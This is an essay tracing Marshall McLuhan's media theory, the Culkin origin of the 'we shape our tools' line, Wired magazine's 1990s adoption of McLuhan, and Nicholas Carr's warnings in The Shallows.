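# Marshall McLuhan's Legacy: Wired, Nicholas Carr and Writers on AI

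## What McLuhan argued, and the line about tools that he did not write

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian professor of English at the University of Toronto and a Catholic convert. In the 1960s he became the most famous media theorist in the world. He told Playboy in 1969 that he began studying American popular culture as a young teacher in Wisconsin, because he was "incapable of understanding" his students. He became known for two books, *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964), the latter of which grew out of a report for American educational broadcasters. His central claim was that technologies change the people who use them, whatever they use them for. The technology magazine Wired later named him its "patron saint", while the critic Nicholas Carr read McLuhan's idea of numbing, and a line by McLuhan's friend John Culkin, as a warning about the internet.

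### Media, extensions and numbness

McLuhan used "medium" to mean any technology that extends a part or power of a human being, not just newspapers and television. Clothing extends the skin, the wheel extends the foot, and the phonetic alphabet extends the eye. Electric communication, from the telegraph onwards, extends the whole central nervous system. Railways and light bulbs are also media in this sense.

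That wide definition makes sense of his best-known slogan, "the medium is the message". For McLuhan, the message of a technology is the change of scale, pace or pattern that it brings into people's lives. Railways produced new kinds of cities, work and leisure, in the tropics and in the north, whatever freight the trains carried. Aircraft then began to dissolve the cities that railways had built, whatever they carried. Electric light is his purest case because it has no content unless someone uses it to spell out words. It can light brain surgery or night baseball, and in both cases it abolishes the old division between day and night. When a medium does have content, that content is an older medium, which people notice while missing the new one. Writing contains speech, print contains writing, and the telegraph contains print.

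McLuhan was attacking the common-sense view that a tool is neutral. David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcaster RCA, had said of the products of science that "it is the way they are used that determines their value". McLuhan applied the same reasoning to apple pie, the smallpox virus and firearms, and called it "the voice of the current somnambulism". The smallpox example is funny and weakens Sarnoff's claim somewhat, since a virus does harm whatever anyone intends, but it doesn't show that use never matters. The railway example supports the modest claim that a technology's form has large effects that what it carries doesn't explain. McLuhan regularly made a much stronger claim. In 1969 he told Playboy that content matters about as much as "the stenciling on the casing of an atomic bomb".

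McLuhan also argued that extending a part of the body numbs it. In his example of the wheel, writing and money speed up exchange, so people have heavier loads to move than their feet can comfortably manage. In his account, the central nervous system treats the overworked function like any irritation it cannot escape and cuts it off, so the work of the foot passes from the body to a device. He calls this "autoamputation". The wheel relieves the strain, but it also performs the foot's work at a new intensity, which the nervous system can bear only by blocking perception of it. The user therefore goes numb where the tool has extended him, and no longer recognises the tool as part of himself. McLuhan found the same sequence in the myth of Narcissus. In his reading, Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person, rather than falling in love with himself, and ended up serving an image he didn't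 know was his own.

McLuhan took the physiology behind his idea of numbing from Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, two medical researchers who worked on stress and disease, and he granted that neither had set out to explain technology. He also drew on examples of shock. A person who falls unexpectedly feels no pain at first, and dental patients using a device called the audiac could turn up the noise in their headphones until they stopped feeling the drill. These effects are real, but they last for minutes, so they tell us little about what a carter fails to notice after twenty years of using wheels.

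McLuhan also claimed that strengthening one sense shifts the balance among the others in a "fairly predictable" way, but his own example shows how hard this is to test. He wrote that television made Europeans more visual and Americans less so because the two cultures started with different balances. He may be right, but he offered no independent way to measure the starting balance, and without one almost any result would fit. His idea of numbing is an analogy, but it contains a plausible observation, that people stop noticing a tool they use constantly. He put this better in the interview, where he said people are as unaware of a new technology's effects as "a fish of the water it swims in".

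Later writers also took the idea of the global village from McLuhan. He argued that electricity moves information instantly, so distance no longer keeps people out of one another's affairs. "As electrically contracted, the globe is no more than a village," he wrote. The phrase has since come to sound cosy, which he did not intend. Villagers know each other's business and quarrel about it, and he told Playboy that conflict and discord were as likely in the global village as love and harmony. He also expected that people there would have no use for private ballots, political parties or democracy "as we know it today".

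### Bees, thermostats and the question of control

In the chapter on Narcissus, McLuhan argued that to use a tool is to serve it. He called the canoeist the "servomechanism" of his canoe, and the executive that of his clock, after the device that keeps correcting itself to follow a signal. The most notorious sentence in the book follows: "Man becomes, as it were, the sex organs of the machine world". People improve machines because machines bring them wealth, and this lets machines evolve, much as bees let plants reproduce by visiting flowers for nectar. Nobody forces the bee, and its visits help decide which flowers there will be, but it never chooses among possible meadows. The analogy suggests that people have similarly limited room to form their own aims and act on them.

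When he repeated the comparison five years later, in 1969, he added the cyberneticist, "and soon the entire world", as servants of the computer. He told his interviewer, Eric Norden, that it was already feasible for computers to run "a network of global thermostats" to regulate a society's mood through its media. If Italians needed to read more newspapers during an election, the system could give them five hours less television. If radio had overheated Venezuela the month before, the system could add 25 hours of television to cool the country down.

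Norden asked how that differed from brainwashing. McLuhan conceded that it might be brainwashing, "or far worse", and said he did not want to sound like a Hiroshima physicist praising nuclear energy in the first days of August 1945. He then dismissed the worry, comparing it to a fear that municipal lighting would stop people from adjusting their own lamps. The comparison is poor because householders control their own lamps, while somebody else chooses the dose for the Venezuelan in his example, and McLuhan never said who that would be.

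When pressed on whether he was encouraging people to give up control, McLuhan replied that he was advocating nothing and could not stop these trends even if he thought them disastrous. Passages like this are why critics call him a technological determinist, meaning someone who thinks technology is the main cause of social change and largely escapes human control. The label only partly fits, because in the same conversation he insisted that people who understand what media do to them gain "a measure of control" over those media, and *Understanding Media* promises its readers more autonomy. The two positions are roughly compatible if a society cannot refuse a new medium but can soften or offset its effects when it sees them coming. He thought only a whole society could do this, through something like a global education programme, because the lone individual was "helpless". He also admitted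 that no society had ever managed it.

### Neither booster nor simple critic

Readers who met McLuhan through his slogans often assumed that he liked what he described, and he complained about this. In *Marshall McLuhan*, Morrison quotes him saying in 1966 that he was "resolutely opposed to all innovation, all change" and studied new things to learn "where to turn off the buttons". When Norden asked for his private opinion, he said he viewed the upheaval with "total personal dislike and dissatisfaction". His first book, *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), dates from a period when, by his own account, he equated the Industrial Revolution with original sin. He gave up moralising because he found it useless, but his tastes do not seem to have changed much.

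Yet McLuhan sounded close to rapture by the end of the interview, which Playboy published in March 1969. He spoke of humanity as one family and the planet as a work of art, and called birth in such an age "a precious gift". Earlier, he imagined computers carrying people beyond language into a shared consciousness, which he called a new interpretation of "the mystical body of Christ". In Catholic teaching, the mystical body is the Church, whose members form a single body with Christ at its head. McLuhan, a devout Catholic, was suggesting that electronics might bring about a version of it.

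Two months later he wrote to Jacques Maritain, the French Catholic philosopher, whose *Art and Scholasticism* he had read as a student at Cambridge. *Autobiography* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2015) dates the letter to 6 May 1969. In it he judged the same development a counterfeit. He argued that the electric information environment, because it has no bodily substance, encourages people to mistake the world for something spiritual. He called the result a facsimile of the mystical body and a manifestation of the Anti-Christ. The letter also restates the idea behind the bee image more soberly, in a line that William Kuhns quotes in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, the McLuhan estate's online collection. There McLuhan claims that evolution "has shifted from biology to technology".

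McLuhan expressed some of his fear in public as well as to a fellow believer. In the March interview, he told Norden that electric media might usher in the millennium or realise the Anti-Christ. In the May letter, he stated the darker possibility as a firm judgement. In a typescript of the same year, "The Papal Interval", which Kuhns also quotes, he called the meeting of the information environment and the mystical body a frontier that was "trackless and opaque". That may be the most candid of the three texts. Readers can find either a prophet of electronic unity or an appalled traditionalist in them, but only if they ignore part of what he wrote.

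### "We shape our tools"

The sentence people most often quote to sum up McLuhan can be traced to Winston Churchill. On 28 October 1943, Churchill asked the House of Commons to set up a committee on rebuilding its chamber, which a German bomb had destroyed in May 1941. "We shape our buildings and afterwards our buildings shape us," he said. He had a practical reason for wanting the old oblong room back, which was that its opposing benches supported a two-party system. In a semicircular chamber, a politician could move gradually from left to right, but in the Commons he had to cross the floor in front of everyone, which Churchill had done twice. He also wanted the chamber to be too small to seat all its members, so that ordinary debates would feel like conversation and great occasions would feel crowded.

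The line about tools comes from John Culkin, a Jesuit priest, professor of communication at Fordham University in New York and friend of McLuhan's. On 18 March 1967 the Saturday Review printed his article "A Schoolman's Guide to Marshall McLuhan", which explained McLuhan's ideas. It contains the sentence "We shape our tools and thereafter they shape us", which This Magazine quotes correctly. Culkin was probably echoing Churchill's line about buildings, perhaps from a misquotation. Popik, in *We shape our buildings, and afterwards our buildings shape us*, lists common misquotations of the 1943 speech, and one of them ends "thereafter they shape us", as Culkin's sentence does.

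*We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us*, a 2013 post on a blog about McLuhan, states that the line in its title does not appear "in any published work by McLuhan at all". Weinberger (2019), in *Tools, senses, and machine learning*, attributes the line to Culkin and adds that it is easily mistaken for McLuhan's because it fits his view of tools so well.

The estate's own collection does connect the line to McLuhan. In 1967 Columbia Records released *The Medium Is the Massage*, a sound collage on LP to accompany the paperback of the same name, which McLuhan had made with the designer Quentin Fiore and the producer Jerome Agel. Kuhns notes that an "anonymous voice" on the record says "We become what we behold" and then "We shape our tools, and thereafter, our tools shape us". He transcribes three more versions from side B. In one "our tools reshape us", in another we make our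 tools and they "remake us", and the shortest is "The tools we shape, reshape us". These may be separate passages in the collage or different hearings of the same passage.

Kuhns is fairly careful about sources. On the website of the Estate of Marshall McLuhan, he describes keeping quotations on index cards in shoeboxes for decades, with a source for each, and being annoyed when two printed selections left the sources out. He also includes a longer version of the line about tools, ending "and then our tools ape us", but warns that he got it from a podcaster and that nothing confirms McLuhan ever said it.

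The usual correction needs amending because the line, though apparently absent from McLuhan's books, is on a commercial record with his name on the cover. That doesn't establish that he wrote it. The album's credits, as Musicalphabet's *Marshall McLuhan* reproduces them, name McLuhan, Fiore and Agel as joint writers of every track and list "John Culkin, S.J." among the voices.

The Saturday Review article came out almost four months before the record, which went on sale on 6 July 1967. The recording dates might narrow the gap, but the album's credits give only the year. Printed sources also can't settle who first said the line aloud. Culkin may have coined it and brought it to the studio, Agel may have taken it from the magazine, or McLuhan may have been saying something like it to friends for years. A commenter at The Free Press who attended McLuhan's Fordham lectures in 1967–68 remembers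 the line as "a favorite way of distilling his perspective", but doesn't say whose favourite it was, and the article was already out by then. On present evidence, Culkin has the best claim to the wording, though McLuhan had a part in publishing it.

The opening words on the LP are more plausibly McLuhan's. In *Understanding Media* he credits William Blake's poem *Jerusalem* with explaining why men "have become what they have beheld", and he traces the idea back to Psalm 115, which describes people who grow like the idols they make. The LP joined this idea from Blake to the line about tools, which Culkin had adapted from Churchill, and the combined quotation circulated under McLuhan's name.

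The line has spread widely. The designer Wilson Miner, in a talk called "When We Build", placed it in *Understanding Media*. Kappan's *We become what we behold*, a column in an education magazine, attributes it to McLuhan but has "afterward" in place of "thereafter", which is closer to Churchill's wording. In *The Medium is the Massage response*, a Baruch College student writing about phones and Instagram says it is the line from the 1967 book that "really stuck with me". The quotation site Quotewise still credits it to McLuhan.

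Some writers who correct the attribution make other errors. Jones and Hafner, in *Afterword*, rightly name Culkin, but they quote the LP's longer wording and cite page 54 of an article that ran on pages 51–53 and 71–72, according to the 2013 post's reference. *What did he mean by that?* reports that a Guardian article had pointed to Culkin by 2011, but the passage it reproduces from that article misquotes Churchill.

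Although McLuhan did not write the line, the thought is largely his. In 1964 he wrote that a person using technology "is perpetually modified by it and in turn finds ever new ways of modifying" it. Four days after Culkin's article appeared, a Canadian newspaper quoted McLuhan as saying that television "is remaking us in its own image", a remark that Kuhns preserves.

But Culkin's line about tools leaves out numbing, which is what makes McLuhan's version alarming. Culkin describes a fair exchange between a maker and a tool, and a reader can accept that and resolve to watch the tools more carefully. McLuhan held that people lose the ability to notice what their tools are doing to them. Culkin's process also begins with people shaping a tool, presumably on purpose, whereas McLuhan's wheel example begins with an overloaded nervous system throwing off a function to protect itself.

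On this point the line is closer to Churchill than to McLuhan. Churchill was not numb to the chamber in which he had spent forty years. He knew how its oblong shape affected politicians, and he asked for another oblong room to preserve that effect. McLuhan could have replied that people see an environment clearly only once a new one has replaced it, and that the old chamber was rubble when Churchill described it so clearly. Still, the speech shows people choosing a structure for its effect on them, which gives them more control than McLuhan's bee has.

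### His standing in 1980

The article, paperback and record all came out in 1967, when McLuhan was near the height of his fame. General Motors had paid him to explain that the car was obsolete. But many academics agreed with the critic Christopher Ricks, who described his style as "a viscous fog through which loom stumbling metaphors". His forecasts did not help his reputation either. In 1969 he told Playboy that New York and Los Angeles would vanish like the dinosaur, that antigravity would replace the automobile, that the stock market would soon be dead and that the United States would break up into ministates. He also promised to discard any statement that events did not bear out.

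During the 1970s, the invitations and attention dwindled. McLuhan got a laugh playing himself in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* (1977), but as a thinker he seemed to belong to the 1960s. A stroke in 1979 left him almost unable to speak, and the University of Toronto moved to close his research centre soon afterwards. He died on 31 December 1980.

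## Wired makes McLuhan its patron saint, 1993–1998

Twelve years after McLuhan's death, the new San Francisco magazine Wired listed him on its masthead as "patron saint". Its founders, Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, had earlier published Electric Word, a small English-language computer magazine in Amsterdam. Kevin Kelly recalled in Edge's *Digerati* (1996), a book of interviews with internet figures, that very few people saw Electric Word and he had raved about it in reviews. After it closed, the pair came to California and made him Wired's executive editor.

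Kelly writes in *Proverbs of St. McLuhan*, on his blog The Technium, that he "anointed" McLuhan a saint in reference to McLuhan's "cosmic faith", and he compares him to the priests of Delphi. Kelly had his own reasons to notice that faith. He was raised Catholic and drifted away from the Church. Then, as a young photographer with nowhere to stay in Jerusalem, he fell asleep in the Church of the Holy Sepulchre and woke on Easter morning a believer. Ripatrazone, in *How Marshall McLuhan Was the Patron Saint of Wired Magazine*, thinks the title might seem like a joke if Kelly were not religious, though it could easily have been both a joke and a tribute.

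Brett Robinson, in Church Life Journal's *The Patron Saint of Media Studies*, dates the masthead to 1992, but the first issue is dated March/April 1993, as Butler (2023) confirms in *WIRED Magazine, Issue 1*. Mediamatic's *Wired*, a review from the time, records an earlier launch, with 175,000 copies, at the MacWorld trade show in January 1993. In 1992 the magazine was still being prepared. Stevenson (2013), in *The web as exception*, found that Kelly and Wired's first employee, Will Kreth, were asking for ideas from May 1992 on the WELL, an early online discussion system.

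### The first issue

The cover carried McLuhan's name and a blurred close-up of the novelist Bruce Sterling, who had written about the American military's use of computers. The words "The Medium…" ran off the right-hand edge, and a McLuhan quotation stretched across a spread on the following pages. It came from the 1967 paperback *The Medium is the Massage*, in which McLuhan wrote that electric technology was "reshaping and restructuring patterns of social interdependence" and that people would have to reconsider "every institution formerly taken for granted".

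Inside, the critic Camille Paglia talked about McLuhan with Stewart Brand, who had created the Whole Earth Catalog in the 1960s. Paglia had read McLuhan in the mid-1960s at Binghamton University, where his books were on her reading lists. "What's happened to him," she asked. She complained that academics had taken up Lacan and Foucault, French theorists who in her view had no awareness of mass media, while McLuhan, who had explained popular culture to her, had been neglected. Her complaint flattered Wired's readers, who could feel that they had found a prophet the universities were too snobbish to keep.

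When Rossetto described a revolution, his readers still sent faxes. Butler, leafing through the issue thirty years later, noticed an advertisement for a fax machine as well as an article about putting chips in everything.

### What Rossetto and Kelly took from McLuhan

In his opening editorial, Rossetto said Wired was about "the most powerful people on the planet today", whom he called the Digital Generation, and not about technology. He said they had foreseen how computers, telecommunications and media would merge, and "they are making it happen". A passage preserved in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet compares the social changes under way to the discovery of fire.

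The scale of this vision came from McLuhan's idea that a new medium remakes every institution, whatever people use it for. On that view, a magazine about modems was also about government, schooling and the family, and Wired's writers covered one institution after another. In the fourth issue, the novelist Michael Crichton predicted that the mass media would be gone within ten years.

The quotation on the opening spread presents electric technology as a force people have to adjust to, but Rossetto's editorial credits the change to a particular group of people, Wired's readers. McLuhan had described the users of a new technology as numb to it, a description unlikely to attract subscribers. Rossetto was not consistent, since the same editorial says the digital revolution is "whipping through our lives like a Bengali typhoon", as if no one were causing it. McLuhan had wavered similarly over whether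 people could control how media affected them.

The other idea *Wired* borrowed from McLuhan was that electric networks have no single centre. One of the McLuhan lines Kelly likes to quote is "Electric speeds create centers everywhere." Kelly argued in 1996 that large systems cannot cope with fast change unless control is decentralised. In an interview the same year (Hudson 1996, *What Kind of Libertarian?*), Rossetto said that television had three networks and the internet had 500,000 websites. Anyone with a computer and cheap access could publish without asking a programming director at NBC, which was still remarkable in 1996.

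Rossetto's own website fits the theory awkwardly, because the network could have supported many centres but he preferred one. HotWired, Wired's separate web publication, opened in October 1994. Howard Rheingold, who had just written a book on virtual communities, and the producer Jonathan Steuer wanted it to be a public forum as much as a publication. According to Stevenson, Rossetto resisted any feature that played down Wired's editorial voice, and Rheingold and Steuer left soon after the launch.

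Kelly was more guarded than his reputation suggests. He told Edge that he doubted the "utopian dream" in which the internet brings only good social changes, and that many of the new possibilities would be harmful. He also said that "technology shapes our thought, just as our thought shapes technology", which is nearly Culkin's line about tools and just as even-handed. Kelly was an optimist because he valued choice. Each new medium, he argued, adds options without removing the earlier ones, so a person who wants to make art can now paint, sculpt or make films. McLuhan would have objected that a new medium also changes how people use their senses, so people who have grown used to film may not see paintings as they did before.

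To his credit, Kelly said that he and the other optimists would be proved wrong if people looked back after ten years and found fewer places to make art or less room to think. It is fairly easy to check whether there are fewer places to make art, but very hard to check whether people have less room to think.

### The proverbs

Kelly opens his blog page by saying that McLuhan dictated much of his work from a couch while students took it down, and so "no one really needs to read McLuhan". He thinks it is better to hear the quotations second hand, and offers 47 of them as proverbs. Kelly says they come from a few of the lesser-known books, but 42 are from *Understanding Media*.

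Kelly's selection mixes hopeful lines with warnings. In one of the hopeful lines, McLuhan says computers promise to bypass languages in favour of a cosmic consciousness. In another proverb, he calls new media "a huge collective surgery" performed on society "with complete disregard for antiseptics". He also warns that once people have surrendered their senses and nerves to private manipulation, "we don't really have any rights left". A proverb from *The Gutenberg Galaxy* reads: "As our senses have gone outside us, Big Brother goes inside."

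Kelly did include McLuhan's darker ideas, so it is wrong to say that everyone in Wired's circle left them out. But he presented them as separate proverbs, with one about surgery a few lines away from one about cosmic consciousness, and nothing prompts the reader to ask how both could be true. The sentence about people as the sex organs of the machine world appears with an ellipsis in place of McLuhan's comparison to the bee. Without that comparison and the argument about numbness that leads up to it, the line can be taken as a compliment to inventors. Nicholas Carr later drew his warning from the same book by following that argument.

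### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two lecturers at the University of Westminster, wrote the best-known attack on Wired. In his introduction to their book *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Barbrook recalls Cameron thrusting a copy of the magazine at him in 1995, fed up with English people who would never privatise the National Health Service but accepted every free-market idea about the internet. They wrote their reply over a few weeks, "with the aid of plenty of beer and weed", partly as a manifesto for their new research centre. It appeared that year in the London magazine Mute and on the mailing list nettime.

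Barbrook and Cameron argue in *The Californian Ideology* (1995) that some Bay Area radicals of the 1960s, influenced by McLuhan, believed the merging of media, computing and telecommunications would inevitably create an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship. These radicals built community radio stations and home-made computers to help bring it about. On the New Right, Newt Gingrich, the Republican leader of the House of Representatives, and the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler later adopted this belief in inevitability, but expected the same technologies to produce an electronic marketplace of entrepreneurs, free of government. According to Barbrook and Cameron, Wired's writers promoted both visions uncritically.

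People who want less regulation normally have to argue that it would be better. Determinists who believe that technology is dissolving the state anyway can present the same preference as a forecast, and treat opponents as people who haven't noticed what is happening. Barbrook and Cameron accuse Kelly of going further and treating the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution as the same thing.

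They answer with examples from history. The British government gave £17,470, a large sum in 1834, towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, an early calculating machine. IBM built its first programmable digital computer after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Federal money kept the internet going for most of its first twenty years, while hobbyists wrote many of its programs in their spare time. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that free enterprise built the network alone, but they do not show that it should run on public money from then on. Barbrook conceded in 2015 that Wired had one very convincing argument, which was that the internet was being built on the West Coast.

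Their account of McLuhan is less reliable than their history of computing. They say he preached that new technology would empower individuals and overthrow big business and big government. Some of his sentences sound like that, including one they quote, "Dialogue supersedes the lecture." But he had also proposed adjusting whole nations' moods by computer, and he thought the lone individual helpless. They were describing McLuhan as the hippies had read him. Their evidence about California was also second-hand. In Schneider (2023), *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Barbrook says they were too busy setting up a degree course to do research there, and worked from books, magazines and the internet.

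Rossetto replied in Mute in 1996, accusing the pair of "profound ignorance of economics". He argued that Europe's approach had already failed because governments had spent taxes on disastrous projects with large companies such as Siemens and Philips. Salon's *The Cybercommunist Manifesto* (1999) quotes his insults, including "out to lunch" and "anal retentive", but ranks the pair's essay among the most penetrating critiques of its kind. Barbrook told Schneider that Rossetto was most annoyed by the pair's mockery of "Jeffersonian democracy", the magazine's ideal for the internet, and by their reminder that Jefferson owned slaves.

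Rossetto more or less accepted the charge of determinism. He told Hudson that the left should "stop fighting the inevitable" and that there was no alternative to a world "out of control". When Hudson raised the complaint that Kelly's ideas amounted to social Darwinism, Rossetto said this was like blaming the weatherperson for the weather. McLuhan had defended himself in nearly the same way in 1969, but he disliked the changes he described. Rossetto also said in the same interview that covering the revolution "is itself being an agent of change", which weakens his comparison, because forecasters don't affect the weather.

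He was also confident that anyone who predicted top-down control of the internet did not know what they were talking about, a view that has held up poorly. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, describe how the electronic agora became largely unregulated social media platforms, and the electronic marketplace became platform capitalism and a surveillance economy.

Barbrook himself borrowed from McLuhan. In 1998 the organiser of a McLuhan conference at Fordham, Culkin's old university, asked him for something provocative. He said that the internet was the only working model of communism in history, and that the American military had funded it. He called this a McLuhan-style "thought probe", an exaggeration meant to make people look again.

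### From the communes to Wired

Barbrook and Cameron argue that the media and computer industries took over what idealistic activists had begun. Turner (2006), in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, follows Brand's circle from 1968 to 1998 and finds that there was less to take over. He tries to explain how people came to see computers differently. In 1964, protesting students at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they felt that their leaders treated them as data. Thirty years later, many people saw computers as tools for personal freedom.

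Turner argues that the counterculture was never one movement. Some young people marched and organised, while others gave up on politics and put their trust in tools and altered consciousness. Tens of thousands set out for communes between 1967 and 1970. They read McLuhan, the cybernetics founder Norbert Wiener and the designer Buckminster Fuller, and drew from all three a picture of the world as a single pattern of information. They had grown up under the threat of nuclear war and found that picture comforting. Brand's Whole Earth Catalog offered them deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside Wiener's books and Hewlett-Packard calculators.

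Wired had close ties to Brand's circle. Brand founded the WELL in 1985, and Kelly edited the Whole Earth Review before he joined the magazine. Stevenson adds that Kelly brought writers with him, and that some early investors came from a consultancy Brand had helped to found. Gingrich's appearance on Wired's cover was consistent with the values of the people who went to the communes, who had already preferred technology and enterprise to government.

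This explains the first issue better than a theory of capture does, because Brand appeared in it, talking about an author his circle had been reading for 25 years. It also counts against McLuhan's strong claim. Turner insists that nothing in a computer network requires it to flatten a hierarchy or make anyone whole. In an office, the same network can bind an employee more tightly to the corporation. Turner grants that the machines had changed, from room-sized calculators to small computers linked by telephone, and McLuhan could fairly have called those two different media. But if the small, linked computers can serve either a commune or a personnel department, their form doesn't determine their social effects, and people's hopes for them came largely from Brand and his friends.

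### Two religious readings

Robinson objects in Church Life Journal that Wired canonised the wrong man. He calls McLuhan "a techno-heretic in electric sheep's clothing", a satirist whom technologists mistook for an ally. McLuhan went to Mass daily. He wrote to his mother that everything "hateful and devilish and inhuman" about modern industrial society was Protestant in origin. He applied his own slogan to Christ, as the one case in which medium and message are fully the same. Robinson also quotes the letter to Maritain about a counterfeit mystical body. On Robinson's reading, only Christ, not technology, could restore human nature.

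This is persuasive as biography but weaker as a description of Wired, because Robinson sets McLuhan against "the secular elites of Silicon Valley" and Kelly, who chose McLuhan as the magazine's patron saint, was not secular. Kelly believes that technology "can teach us about God", and Ripatrazone quotes him betting that it is a better mirror of God than nature is. He wants people to act as stewards of technology, as they might of the natural world. He and Robinson disagree about theology, and both can quote McLuhan in support. The more rapturous parts of the Playboy interview support Kelly, but his reading leaves out McLuhan's fear that the likeness might be fake, which would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to see God in technology.

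Robinson's charge fits Rossetto better. Rossetto also had a Catholic upbringing, but he told Hudson, "I don't believe in religions." Later in the conversation he cited the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, who had written of the earth clothing itself with a brain and meant this vision to lead to God. Rossetto called the metaphor "pretty accurate", but he had dropped God from the vision.

Some people at Wired did notice McLuhan's warnings. In a 1996 essay for the magazine, which Ripatrazone quotes, the contributing editor Gary Wolf wrote that it is comforting to think McLuhan outdated, because it "alleviates our shame at not living up to his demands". Wolf likened McLuhan's pleas and predictions of doom to the prophecies of the early Church. McLuhan remained the magazine's patron saint throughout Rossetto's five years as editor. HotWired was using up the company's money, and after an attempt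 to sell shares to the public failed, Rossetto and Metcalfe had to sell the business in 1998.

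## Nicholas Carr reads McLuhan as a warning

Nicholas Carr began writing about McLuhan nine years after Rossetto and Metcalfe sold Wired, and he did so as a sceptic. He had studied English, worked in management consulting and edited the Harvard Business Review. There, as Rob Lucas recounts in New Left Review, he upset Bill Gates and other industry leaders in 2003 by arguing that information technology gives no company a lasting advantage, because its rivals can buy the same technology. Carr's first essay on McLuhan was a Guardian column, which the technology writer Scott Rosenberg discussed on his blog, Wordyard, on 1 November 2007.

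In *McLuhan's web*, the full text of that column, Carr quoted Kelly's remark that McLuhan "was really talking about the Internet". Kelly wrote it as a back-cover blurb for Paul Levinson's *Digital McLuhan*, and Levinson complained in the comments that the Guardian had kept the blurb but cut the mention of his book. Carr half agreed with Kelly, since blogs, podcasts and home-made videos did look like the participation McLuhan had expected from electric media. But interactive media also gather information about their users, which makes them better tools for manipulation, and Carr concluded that McLuhan had "sounded a warning as much as a welcome".

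*McLuhan at 100*, which Carr wrote for the centenary of McLuhan's birth in July 2011, reviews what McLuhan got right and wrong. Carr was impressed that McLuhan had looked at a Xerox machine in 1966 and foreseen the book turning into an information service. He thought McLuhan's biggest mistake was to expect the telephone, radio and television to push the alphabet out of the centre of Western culture. Instead, the networks filled up with text, and people started using their telephones to read and write. This criticism is less fair now that people watch so much short video on their phones, but speech and images have so far not displaced writing.

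The mistake creates a problem for Carr too. McLuhan thought the linear, bookish mind would fade because text would fade. Carr thinks it is fading among people who look at text all day, so he needs a different cause. He blames the way the internet delivers text, in short pieces full of links and interruptions.

### The argument of The Shallows

In *The Shallows*, Carr (2010) begins with McLuhan's claim that content distracts people from what a medium does to them. Enthusiasts praised the internet for its abundance of new material and sceptics deplored how crass the material was, so both were arguing about content. McLuhan had compared content to the meat a burglar brings to distract a watchdog. Carr says that while people argue about content, the medium acts on "the nervous system itself".

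He then takes up McLuhan's idea that tools numb whatever they amplify, in a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints. With the power loom, weavers could make far more cloth in a day than they could by hand, but they lost some of their dexterity and their feel for fabric. A farmer in an air-conditioned tractor can till more in a day than his ancestor with a hoe tilled in a month, but he rarely touches the soil. Carr accepts that such trade-offs are often worth making, and that people sometimes want the distance, as when they wear Gore-Tex jackets to keep off the rain. He worries more about what he calls intellectual technologies, such as the map, the clock and the computer, because they amplify and numb reason, perception and memory.

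Carr uses neuroscience to explain how a tool could do this. For most of the twentieth century, scientists thought that the structure of the adult brain was fixed. In 1968 Michael Merzenich, a researcher in Wisconsin, mapped the part of the monkey brain that registers touch on the hand. He cut the hand's sensory nerve, which grew back haphazardly, so that a monkey touched on the lower joint of a finger felt it at the fingertip. A few months later, the monkeys' brains had reorganized to match the regrown nerves. Later researchers found similar changes in healthy brains. Carr concludes that repeated activity strengthens some circuits while unused ones weaken, and that neurons are "entirely indifferent" to whether the result is better thinking.

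Carr finally applies this to the internet, arguing that people spend hours a day scanning, clicking and checking, so they become good at skimming and lose the capacity for sustained attention. He told Five Books that links are valuable because they let readers move quickly between bits of information, but that the same speed discourages contemplation and deep reading. His first example is his own struggle, by 2007, to attend to one thing for more than a couple of minutes. Bruce Friedman, a pathologist at the University of Michigan, told him that he could no longer read *War and Peace* and skimmed any blog post longer than three or four paragraphs.

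### How Carr changes McLuhan

Carr calls neuroplasticity "the missing link" in explaining how media have shaped thought. It gives him a mechanism that McLuhan lacked, but it also changes what numbing means. McLuhan's numbness kept people from noticing what a tool was doing to them, whereas Carr's weaver loses a skill through disuse and may be aware of the loss. Friedman and two other bloggers in the book describe their own decline in detail and say they would not go back. On McLuhan's account, they should have been the least likely to notice it. Carr's version is more modest and much easier to test, since a researcher can measure a weaver's dexterity.

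Carr is also careful to credit the line on tools to Culkin, as Schindler notes in *Shaping and Being Shaped*, a review of the book.

Carr and McLuhan differ most obviously in how they talk about the literate mind. Carr credits it with the imagination of the Renaissance and the reason of the Enlightenment, and fears that it "may soon be yesterday's mind". McLuhan publicly described it as the isolated product of print, and said that electric media would make people whole again. In private he was closer to Carr, and mourned the literate mind mostly in his letters. Rosenberg found him to be "most decidedly a lover of print", and quotes a 1959 letter in which McLuhan predicted that a world joined by computer would make print culture's point of view irrelevant, "no matter how precious". Carr also reads him as a lover of print.

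### Two quotations that Carr shares with Kelly

In *The Shallows*, Carr treats McLuhan's line about people as "the sex organs of the machine world" as the most extreme statement of technological determinism. He restores McLuhan's comparison to bees, which Kelly left out. He also adds an ending that isn't in McLuhan's passage, in which machines learn to reproduce by themselves and "we become dispensable". Carr thus turns a line that Kelly had made sound like a compliment into a warning.

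But Carr doesn't accept the sentence as a description of the world. He places himself between the determinists and people like Sarnoff who think tools are neutral. He says societies can refuse a technology, and cites Japan's long ban on firearms and the Amish refusal of cars. But he finds it hard to believe that anyone "chose" the clock or the map, let alone their side effects.

Both men also quote McLuhan's warning about those who would profit by "taking a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves". Carr used it in 2007 and again in 2011, when he asked whether anyone had ever expressed a darker vision of modern media. On The Technium, Kelly lists it without comment, directly above a proverb in favor of "decentralism and the flexibility of multiple small centers". A reader could easily take the proverb as the remedy for the warning and expect a network of small publishers to break the hold of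 a few broadcasters. That was a reasonable hope in 1993, but by 2011 a handful of companies dominated a network with millions of publishers.

### How good is the evidence?

Carr has strong evidence that experience changes adult brains, and much weaker evidence that the web has changed them in the way he describes.

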